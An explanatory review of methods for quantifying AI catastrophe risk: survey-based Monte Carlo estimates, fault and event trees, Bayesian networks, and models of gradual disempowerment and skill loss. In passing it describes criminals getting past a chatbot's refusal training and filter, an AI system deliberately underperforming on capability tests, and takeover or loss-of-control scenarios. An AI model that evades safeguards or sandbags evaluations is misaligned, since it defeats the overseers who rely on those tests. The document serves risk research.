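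Safeguards may also fail together. For example, governments too divided to agree on a ban might also be too divided to monitor dangerous systems. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, argues that because of how the safeguards relate to each other, someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should estimate a higher risk than the simple calculation gives.

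### Uncertainty about every premise

So far, each premise has had a single probability, but people are also unsure what that probability should be. Bates argued in a 2022 essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, that accounting for this uncertainty makes the future look much safer. Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts as Froolow, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises. The survey assumed that very capable AI would be invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe.

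Bates first calculated a typical answer for each step and multiplied them, which gave 18.7%. Bates then used a Monte Carlo simulation to build 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplying the answers. A single forecast could therefore combine six people's views. The typical result, measured by the geometric mean of odds, was 1.6%. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

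The results are low because high answers can't make up for low ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result. The more steps there are, the greater the chance that at least one is very low.

A simpler case shows how this affects the mean and the median. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and for each step, half the experts estimate a probability of 10% and half estimate 90%. The simulation picks one of these estimates at random for each step.

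| Number of steps at 90% | Share of simulated forecasts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 65.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.81% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.09% |
| 0 | 6.25% | 0.01% |

The median forecast is 0.81%, but the mean is 6.25%, almost eight times higher. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the one forecast in sixteen in which every step has a 90% probability.

### Which figure a decision-maker needs

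Suppose the catastrophe in this example would cost $1 trillion, and a government could prevent it for certain by spending $30 billion. The expected loss is the mean probability times the damage, or $62.5 billion, so the spending is worthwhile. A government that used the median probability would put the loss at $8.1 billion and decide not to spend the money. The catastrophe usually wouldn't happen, but over many such decisions the government would lose more than it saved.

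The mean is therefore the relevant figure for a single decision made now. A reader of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, pointed out that calculating the mean doesn't require a simulation, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the steps are drawn independently. Bates multiplied the ordinary averages of the survey answers and got 9.74%, about six times the headline figure of 1.6%. He replied that any single figure is misleading and that his main point was the spread of results.

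The spread is useful if someone can find out which forecast is right before paying. In the four-step example, a government that knew the true risk would spend the $30 billion only when at least three steps were at 90%, which happens in five cases out of sixteen. Its average total cost, including the losses it chose not to prevent, would be about $12.6 billion instead of $30 billion. Research that revealed the true risk would therefore be worth up to about $17 billion. Bates similarly recommends that funders prepare separate plans for a high-risk and a low-risk world and spend much more on finding out which one we are in.

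It is doubtful, however, that Bates's simulation describes possible worlds. Another reader imagined two people who both put the chance of survival at 50%. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which no research could predict. The other thinks AI is either easy to make safe, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Research would be very valuable if the second person is right and nearly useless if the first is, but Bates's survey records the same answer for both. His simulation shows how much people disagree, which may differ from how much research could discover.

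It also treats the answers to different questions as unrelated. In the four-step example, suppose instead that half of the experts answer 90% to every question and the other half answer 10%. The results are then 65.6% for the first half and 0.01% for the second, and the mean rises from 6.25% to 32.8%, even though each question still gets the same answers. Mixing answers at random creates experts who are pessimistic about one step and optimistic about the next, and there may be few real experts like that.

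Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation, and his data contain some. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, and five of them gave 14 of the 19 answers that low. The simulation spread these low answers across many artificial forecasts. Bates thought the clustering was too weak to overturn his finding that low-risk forecasts outnumber high-risk ones. He may be right, but that doesn't justify basing decisions on the 1.6% figure.

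### Mapping the argument as a network

A chain of premises can represent only one route, and it shows poorly how one uncertain fact affects several steps. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to map the whole debate instead. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main points of disagreement.

Each point in the MTAIR diagram is a disputed claim, and an arrow between two claims means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second. The inputs include progress in computer hardware, competition between developers, and analogies such as human evolution. These feed into claims about how very capable AI might arrive, how suddenly it might improve, and whether people could make it safe or correct mistakes along the way. For example, whether an AI system acts like an agent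 affects whether it would try to improve itself, which affects how quickly its abilities might grow.

The diagram ends in more than one kind of catastrophe. In one, a single AI system or a group of them gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In another, people gradually lose control without anyone seizing such an advantage. The model can combine the probabilities of alternative causes and multiply those of conditions that must all hold, so its users don't have to choose between Carlsmith's framing and Lifland's at the start.

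The team also planned to ask experts for probabilities and run Monte Carlo simulations on the full diagram, but this half of the project was still largely at the planning stage when the team first presented the map. The 2022 report describes an initial version of the software that can take probability estimates, but most of the work it covers is on the structure of the debate. Bates had hoped that MTAIR would soon replace his survey figures with definitive ones.

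Filling in such a diagram takes a lot of work. A yes-or-no claim that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and many of those combinations describe futures that no expert has thought about. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* proposes using language models to automate this work, with the claims arranged in a Bayesian network. Automation could make the diagrams much easier to build and update, but it would not supply the missing evidence for the probabilities.

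## Can the methods used for nuclear plants and aircraft be applied to AI?

Nuclear engineers also estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps, but they can often take the probabilities from the failure records of real pumps and valves. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use its two main diagrams, fault trees and event trees, on a large scale. Several groups have adapted the method to AI. Their versions are useful for working out how criminals might misuse today's systems over the next year, but much less useful for modelling risks over the next fifty years.

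### Reasoning back from a failure and forward from a trigger

To build a fault tree, an engineer starts with an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and lists what could cause it, then what could cause each of those events. The engineer stops at events simple enough to assign a probability, such as a valve sticking. The causes are joined by AND gates, where every cause below the gate has to happen, or OR gates, where any one is enough.

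Suppose an AI company wants to know how likely a criminal is to get hacking help from its chatbot. The company has trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, and a separate filter checks the answers. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time. There is also a 2% chance that the criminal has a stolen copy of the system with neither safeguard. The tree has an AND gate for the two safeguards, and an OR gate above it for the two routes:

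Both safeguards fail: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

The criminal gets help: 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 3%

Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. Here, one set is the failure of both safeguards and the other is the stolen copy alone. Even a perfect filter would leave a 2% risk from the stolen copy, so the company might do better to spend its money on preventing theft.

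An event tree starts with a trigger and follows what could happen next. In a nuclear plant, the trigger might be a loss of coolant, and the tree branches according to whether each safety system works. For the chatbot, the trigger is a malicious request. Out of 1,000 such requests a year, 100 get past the chatbot's training and ten of those get past the filter. If one in five of the resulting attacks works, the company should expect two successful attacks a year.

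### When safeguards fail together

These figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. Engineers worry about common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. If the company built its filter from the same language model as the chatbot, a cleverly worded request might get past both.

Suppose that half of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause. Both then fail 5% of the time for that reason alone. When the shared cause is absent, each still has about a 5.3% chance of failing by itself, so the chance that both fail is

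0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The answer is about 5%, rather than 1%. The filter roughly halves the risk, although the company thought it had cut the risk by a factor of ten. In the event tree, about ten attacks a year succeed instead of two.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that uncertain quantities are independent, and the assumption is rarely justified. A system that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these links takes a lot of work because the number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten.

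### What aircraft have that AI systems lack

US aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Nobody could test an aircraft for that long, so engineers have to calculate the failure rate from smaller events they can measure.

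Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why these methods are hard to apply to AI. An engineer can draw a power grid as a set of generators, transformers and breakers, and combine their failure rates. A large neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts like these. It may also fail in ways nobody anticipated, for example by meeting its stated objective through a method its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

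Touzet and colleagues looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers struggle to offer such guarantees because they can't inspect a trained network and prove what it will never do. Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe AI systems. Until that succeeds, developers have to rely mostly on probability estimates, which are also weaker for AI than for aircraft.

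### An early fault tree for superintelligence

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied fault trees to a long-term AI danger in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). The accident at the top of their tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model concentrates on superintelligence that arises when an AI repeatedly improves itself. Its lower branches cover features of the AI and how people develop and manage it.

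Barrett and Baum also used influence diagrams, which add decisions to a diagram of causes. These diagrams show which branches a particular precaution would affect. They offered the model as a foundation for later quantitative work.

A reactor's fault tree describes existing equipment, whereas Barrett and Baum based theirs on published arguments about superintelligence. Their tree makes those arguments easier to inspect but not more reliable. It also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve a self-improving AI, such as a gradual loss of human control to many ordinary AI systems.

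### Searching widely and estimating roughly

Wisakanto and colleagues are more concerned about overlooking dangers than about estimating them precisely. They therefore have assessors work through a long list covering an AI system's capabilities and knowledge, what it has access to, and which parts of society or the natural world it could harm.

Assessors imagine each item at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from what the system does well and from what it does badly. The combination can be especially dangerous, as when a system is good at planning but poor at noticing side effects. Assessors then trace the steps between the system and the harm, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm.

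Assessors rate severity on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood on nine, from better than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. They can base these ratings partly on evidence from other tests. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that result partly supports an estimate for one step of a misuse scenario.

Broad probability ranges avoid false precision, but their imprecision multiplies when steps are combined. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

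When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest estimate. Their summary also shows the highest risk level found for each group of items, so that averaging can't hide a serious danger. Taking the highest value is sensible for warning of dangers and deciding what to investigate. It works less well for forecasting damage, because the highest of many uncertain estimates will usually be too high, and it tends to rise as assessors consider more scenarios.

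### From a hacking test to an estimate of damage

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI instead model a few scenarios in detail. They have tested their six-step method most thoroughly on cybercrime.

| Step | What the modellers do | Example from cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Choose representative combinations of attacker, target and method | Narrow down 560 possible combinations |
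| Parameters | Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate | Number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of each step, damage |
| Baseline | Estimate these quantities without AI | Use past attacks and incident reports |
| Indicators | Choose measurements of what AI systems can do | Use the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench |
| Elicitation | Ask experts how AI at each level of ability would change the quantities | Ask about five or so benchmark tasks of rising difficulty |
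| Simulation | Fit distributions to the answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation | Obtain a range for damage per year |

In the elicitation step, experts might have to imagine an AI system that can solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. They then estimate the probability that a criminal group with full access to the system would develop a certain type of malicious software. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They can revise their answers after a group discussion.

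Small changes to each step multiply, as with Carlsmith's premises. If AI raises the success rate of each step in a three-step attack by a fifth, the attack succeeds about 1.7 times as often.

The simulation avoids one problem with Bates's survey-based model, which created artificial forecasts by mixing different people's answers. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from a single expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together.

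To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the modellers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right probability.

The experts can take up to a month of part-time work to complete a single risk model. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried language models, instructing them to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. The answers followed trends similar to those of one of two human expert groups, but were substantially more pessimistic about how much AI systems with near-perfect Cybench scores would help attackers.

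SaferAI published its cybercrime results separately, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, AI increased the estimated risk across the types of attack studied. In some scenarios it made attackers more capable, in others it let them attack more often, and in others it let less skilled people commit crimes. In one model of moderately capable attackers, each group carries out many more ransomware attacks once AI systems reach near-perfect scores on BountyBench.

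The choice of defence depends on the reason for an increase. Blocking novices would do little against an experienced gang that uses AI to attack ten times as many companies. The results are still expert judgements rather than measurements.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Their models don't account for the fact that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to work. The models probably also underestimate the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method suits harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption to the job market.

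### Updating an estimate after a test

A Bayesian network, like the MTAIR map, uses arrows to show how each uncertain fact or quantity, called a node, affects the probabilities of others. When someone learns the value of one node, they can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the rest.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Krystal Jackson and several co-authors proposed using such a network to set limits on risk. Their network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, and estimates the probability that the threat passes a level at which a government or company should act, perhaps with an audit or a pause in deployment.

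A network with three nodes shows how an update works. The first node is whether an AI system can carry out serious cyberattacks. It affects the other two, which are whether the system passes a hacking test and whether criminals use it to cause over $1 billion of damage within a year. Suppose that:

- there is a 20% chance that the system is capable of serious attacks
- a capable system passes the test 90% of the time, and any other system passes 20% of the time
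- the chance of the damage is 10% if the system is capable and 1% if it isn't

Before the test, the chance of the damage is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. If the system passes,

P(capable | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53%

P(damage | pass) ≈ 0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 1% ≈ 5.8%

If a regulator had set the limit at 5%, this result would warrant action. If the system fails the test, the chance of the damage drops to about 1.3%.

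How reassuring it is when a system fails a test depends on whether the test revealed what the system can do. Testers may not have tried hard enough, or the system may have deliberately performed badly. If a capable system passes only half the time, a failed test lowers the chance of the damage only from 2.8% to 2.2%. The same problem could affect every risk model that uses test scores, which makes it another common-cause failure. Murray and colleagues expect this problem to influence the results more than any other quantity once modellers include it.

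SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, with small fault and event trees inside it, so the two proposals are mathematically closer than they look. The main difference is that SaferAI models the steps of particular attacks, while the threshold network is meant to represent the wider contest between attackers and defenders.

### Why a year is easier than thirty

Murray and colleagues chose a one-year time frame. They admit their scenarios favour familiar kinds of attack and may miss new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with self-spreading software. They argue that new attacks will probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over that year. This assumption is reasonable for a one-year forecast but can't be relied on for a forecast that extends to 2055.

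A modeller can account for unknown routes to a harm by adding a "leak", the probability that the harm happens in some way the model doesn't include. A leak serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's row labelled "other", and has the same weakness when a technology is new. Murray and colleagues set their leak to zero for simplicity.

The same one-year model can be compatible with very different long-term outcomes, so extending it also requires assumptions about how attackers and defenders will adapt. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs $10 million this year. In ten years, the annual cost will be about $577 million if criminals improve faster than banks and it grows by 50% a year, or about $1 million if banks get ahead and it falls by 20% a year.

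Feedback is part of the difficulty. More attacks lead companies to spend more on defence. That spending reduces attacks, which may lead the companies to cut it again. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain this loop, because its arrows must never lead back to where they started. Modellers can work around this by giving each year its own nodes, so that attacks in 2027 affect defences in 2028, which affect attacks in 2029, but they then need more probabilities for every year they add. Other kinds of model, including the simulations used to study slow changes in society, handle feedback more naturally.

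The models also cover only some of the ways that AI could cause harm. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough to compare two precautions, but showing that a system is safe requires an estimate of how bad things could plausibly get. In cybersecurity, modellers can check for gaps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, but there is no equivalent for loss of control.

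A model's total may not be a lower bound if the estimates in it are too high. If the model covers half of the true risk but its experts overestimate that half by a factor of three, the total is 50% higher than the true risk.

### Simple or detailed models?

Because the total is so uncertain, it is unclear whether modellers should add more detail or less. The workshop participants agreed that models should usually trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, but they disagreed about how finely to divide those steps.

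Dividing a risk model into detailed steps makes estimation easier, because an expert who has to estimate the chance of an entire cyberattack must consider many things at once. Separate steps also show where the attack is most likely to fail, and so where a defence would help most. Benchmark results are easier to match to narrow steps, since benchmarks usually test narrow skills.

The argument for simpler models is that the data are too poor to support the many estimates a detailed model needs. Many participants doubted that extra complexity was worth it, because a detailed model can look accurate while depending heavily on guesses. Errors in the same direction also compound. If experts overestimate every step by 10%, a three-step model comes out 33% too high and a ten-step model about 160% too high.

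Dividing a step can also lose information. An expert may have a good idea of how often government hackers manage to break into a network without knowing how often they use each method. A modeller who asks about each method separately will probably forget some. Different experts may imagine different attacks, so that their combined answers describe an attack that makes no sense. SaferAI compromises by dividing a step until an expert can estimate it, but leaving it whole if good data already exist on how often it succeeds.

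Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement that the field needs several models. A simple model may be better for deciding whether a system has passed a limit, and a detailed one for choosing between precautions. Running different models on the same problem also helps show which results to trust. If one model estimates yearly damage at $50 million and another at $5 billion, neither figure deserves much trust. But if both show that better bank security would prevent more damage than stricter chatbot filters, a government has a reason to improve bank security first.

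Weather forecasters combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI modellers have no comparable record for catastrophes, so they would have to choose the weights by judgement. They would also have to check that the models are independent, since two models that rely on the same five experts will often agree whether or not the experts are right.

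## How are slow and accumulating harms to society modelled?

Engineering models are poorly suited to harms that have many causes, build up over decades and reinforce one another. Researchers have mostly described such harms in causal accounts, which explain in words how one change could lead to the next. In 2025 and 2026, several groups turned small parts of these accounts into equations and simulations.

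### Erosion followed by a shock

Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative route to catastrophe, in which small disruptions leave society too weak to survive a further shock. For example, a cyberattack that closes the banks for three days might be a nuisance where people trust official announcements, but could start riots where people can no longer tell real announcements from fake ones.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the elements of Kasirzadeh's main scenario: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and infringement of rights.

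Kasirzadeh's account depends on a threshold, a level of damage beyond which society can no longer absorb a shock. She suggests setting thresholds by combining risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and monitoring, but leaves estimating their values to other work. Her account therefore gives a reason to worry about small harms but doesn't show how close any society is to collapse.

### Losing influence without a takeover

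Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over society without any shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems can't run without them. People steer the systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also have to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative, because people do the work. If AI does the work instead, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too.

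In the economy, companies that use AI can undercut companies that pay people, and companies that insist on human approval for every decision may be too slow to compete. As less income goes to workers, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Expectations can speed this up, because if students think AI will soon do a job, fewer train for it, and employers then have to rely on AI.

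Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. This limit on harmful ideas weakens if AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the small, early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

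Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and so need to listen less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would also have fewer people who could disobey an order.

A loss in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their gains on lobbying and advertising, which brings them friendlier laws and more profit. Attempts to fix these losses can also backfire. If the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people keep their spending power but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

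Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues would consider either an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Readers who would be content with a comfortable life under AI management may disagree about relative disempowerment.

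### Harms that make one another worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies the idea to AI through three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make things much worse, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

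Suppose disinformation alone would cost a country $10 billion and cyberattacks alone $20 billion. If false reports during an attack stop people from following safety instructions, the two together might cost $50 billion. Modelling each risk separately would give a total of $30 billion and leave out the $20 billion caused by their interaction.

Bales assumes a fairly familiar future in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. This makes his account useful to people who doubt Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking systems. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong and doesn't weigh possible benefits, such as AI helping cyber defenders more than attackers. That is reasonable because he claims only that the danger deserves study, but estimating its probability would require weighing the benefits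 too.

### Drawing the loops

The accounts of Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and Bales are narratives, with no estimate of how fast anything happens. A common first step towards a formal model is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions.

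A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) gives regular audits that detect and correct bias as an example of a balancing loop in AI governance. The signs show which kind a loop is, because a loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing and any other loop is reinforcing:

- **Reinforcing:** more delegation to AI → less human skill (−) → more delegation (−)
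- **Balancing:** more delegation to AI → more visible failures (+) → stricter rules (+) → less delegation (−)

Some published work on AI stops at this stage or before it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes its feedback loops in words. In one, AI-made misinformation is followed by deregulation, which benefits the people who spread the misinformation. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws a flowchart from capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford basic necessities, and states that the work contains no quantitative modelling.

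Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Traders had spent years handing over work to algorithms. That day, US share prices plunged, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The crash is a good example of a sudden failure in a system that changed slowly, but it's weak evidence that such failures are permanent, because prices recovered.

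A diagram can show that delegation has both a reinforcing and a balancing loop, but it can't show which will dominate, because that depends on how strong each loop is.

### A small worked example

System dynamics quantifies the loops using stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, like the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. Feedback occurs when the size of the stock affects the flow.

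The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The stock R is the share of social functions that AI runs, such as approving loans or assessing benefit claims. Each year it changes by

aR(1 − R) − bR

The first part is adoption. It is slow when few organisations use AI, because there are few examples to copy, and slow again when few functions remain to hand over. The second part is the functions that institutions take back from AI, a share b of those it runs each year. R stops changing when the two parts are equal, at R = 1 − b/a.

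In both futures below, a is 0.3 and AI starts with 5% of functions. They differ only in the rate at which institutions take functions back.

| Year | R if institutions take back 10% a year | R if institutions take back 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 11% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 23% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 54% | 9.0% |
| Long run | 67% | 17% |

After one year, R differs by less than one percentage point between the futures. A survey that measured R to within two points either way would be too imprecise to distinguish them, even though AI ends up running two-thirds of society's functions in one of them. By year five the gap would be clear, but R would also be growing faster in the first future, so reversing course would take more effort.

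Nothing in this example is permanent. If R had reached 67% and institutions then began taking back 25% a year, R would fall to 17%. To represent gradual disempowerment, b has to shrink as R grows, because people lose the skill or the authority to take functions back. If b = 0.4(1 − R)², for example, R falls to zero from any starting point below 25% and rises to 100% from any above it. The model now has a tipping point only because of the new assumption about b, so evidence that society has such a tipping point would have to be evidence about how b behaves.

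### Simulating individuals

System dynamics usually tracks totals and averages. An agent-based model instead simulates many individual people or organisations that follow rules and interact with each other. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) uses Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, as its standard example. Simulated agents live on a grid where "sugar" is plentiful in some places and scarce in others. Borders, trade and segregation can appear when the modellers give the agents more abilities and preferences, even though nobody programmed those outcomes directly.

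A few modellers have added AI to simulations of this kind. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) builds five versions of an economy, from one with only human workers to one where AI agents produce goods independently and benefit from being connected. It measures the effect on total output, which is a poor guide to disempowerment because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, output could soar while people lost control of it.

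*Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents* (2025) simulates 100 humans and 500 AI agents. It draws their characteristics from uniform distributions, in which every value in a range is equally likely, because nobody knows the true distribution. This is a common assumption in such cases, but a population where extreme trust in AI is as likely as moderate trust may behave quite differently from a real one.

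Other researchers replace the simple rules with language models that decide what each agent does. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of such agents formed shared conventions, and a committed minority could tip a group into adopting a new one. The paper also warns that language models are inconsistent and biased when simulating people, and it uses simple rules for its own simulations. A modeller can switch off a simple rule to see its effect, which is much harder to do with a language model.

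### When people forget how to do the work

The most developed formal models concern the loss of skill. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. AI's own capability is K. If everyone faces the average level of social pressure, their equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

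dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

In the first equation, people learn by practising the tasks they still do, and learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε means that people with no skill can still learn. People forget in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people and when other people are delegating.

Park and colleagues ran an agent-based version with 100 simulated people. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. A small improvement in AI near the threshold of about 0.85 caused human capability to collapse. The equations alone gave losses 46% to 152% larger, because some people in the simulation adopted little AI and kept their skills.

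Park and colleagues also simulated a rule requiring people to do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.90, doing 20% of tasks unaided raised capability from 0.16 to 0.31. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people would still have lost most of what they could do. Keeping capability above half required doing 40% of tasks unaided.

Some parts of this model have much stronger evidence than others. Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate to match four cases: students using a chatbot, doctors using AI in colonoscopies, drivers using satellite navigation and pilots using autopilot. Each case supplied only one figure, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. They also fitted the capability equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but many things affect school scores, and using the internet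 is not the same as delegating work to AI. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data support their rates of skill loss but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

It is also unclear where today's AI falls on the scale. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four benchmarks by expert human scores. By that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and later models reached 0.94 or more, which would already put society well past the threshold. But Park and colleagues caution that benchmarks may overstate AI's competence in real work.

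The claim that lost skill would take centuries to rebuild is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the learning rate α. If people stopped using AI completely and α were 10% a year, the equation implies that capability would rise from zero to half in about 46 years. A lower rate would slow recovery, but the model alone doesn't establish the rate for a whole society.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single learner who can delegate tasks to AI. If the learner always delegates the same share of tasks, their skill settles at one level. If they delegate more whenever AI does better than they do, they end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation, depending on the starting point.

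In the model's default settings, AI performs at 0.5 on a scale where perfect skill is 1. A learner who also starts at 0.5 ends up with full skill if they delegate slightly less than a third of tasks at first, and with none if they delegate slightly more. Better AI lowers this threshold. With AI at 0.8, even a learner with a skill of 0.8 is at risk of losing all skill once they delegate more than about 11% of tasks.

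The learner's results can improve at first on the path that ends in lost skill, so short trials of AI tools could be misleading. But Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate the model to real people, and they present it as a way to understand qualitative behaviour. Their learner also never plans ahead, whereas people can, for example when a school bans AI from homework. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economic model, also has a tipping point, between an "augmented" economy, in which AI's goals overlap with what people want, and a "hollow" one.

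### A decline built into the equation

The workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models government institutions in which crises that attract attention take money and staff away from long-term planning, and officials respond by delegating more decisions to AI. In the model, an institution's capacity to question AI's recommendations shrinks each year by 8% times the share of decisions it delegates, and by a further 9% if the capacity goes unused.

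With these rates, the loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years. Slower rates give 40 to 50 years and faster ones 8 to 12. The equation has no term for training, hiring or reform, so capacity can never grow, and changing the rates changes only how quickly it disappears. Sahoo treats the point of no return in all three cases as a sign that the result is robust, but this sensitivity analysis can't test the assumption that capacity never grows, because all three cases share it.

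The historical check also includes budget percentages that can't be right as stated. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86% of the budget, to $92 billion in 2024. But the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion would have been less than 6%. The percentages may refer to some smaller part of the budget.

*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) calls the spread of low-quality models one of the greatest threats to wider use of system dynamics, and notes that automation could produce more of them. The same concern applies to models of slow societal harms, because writing an argument as equations can make it look tested when the equations only restate it.

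### Would people fight back?

Jedlička mainly objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, models only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that society in their scenarios slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He regards this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

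Expectations also matter in Jedlička's account. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people might react to powerful AI before it exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of such AI. The worst disruption could then come from conflict between people before the AI arrives.

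Kulveit and colleagues consider whether social systems could keep each other in check, but argue that the connections between them can spread harm as easily as they can help. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades. This example shows that checks can fail, but not that they usually will, and governments did eventually restrict smoking.

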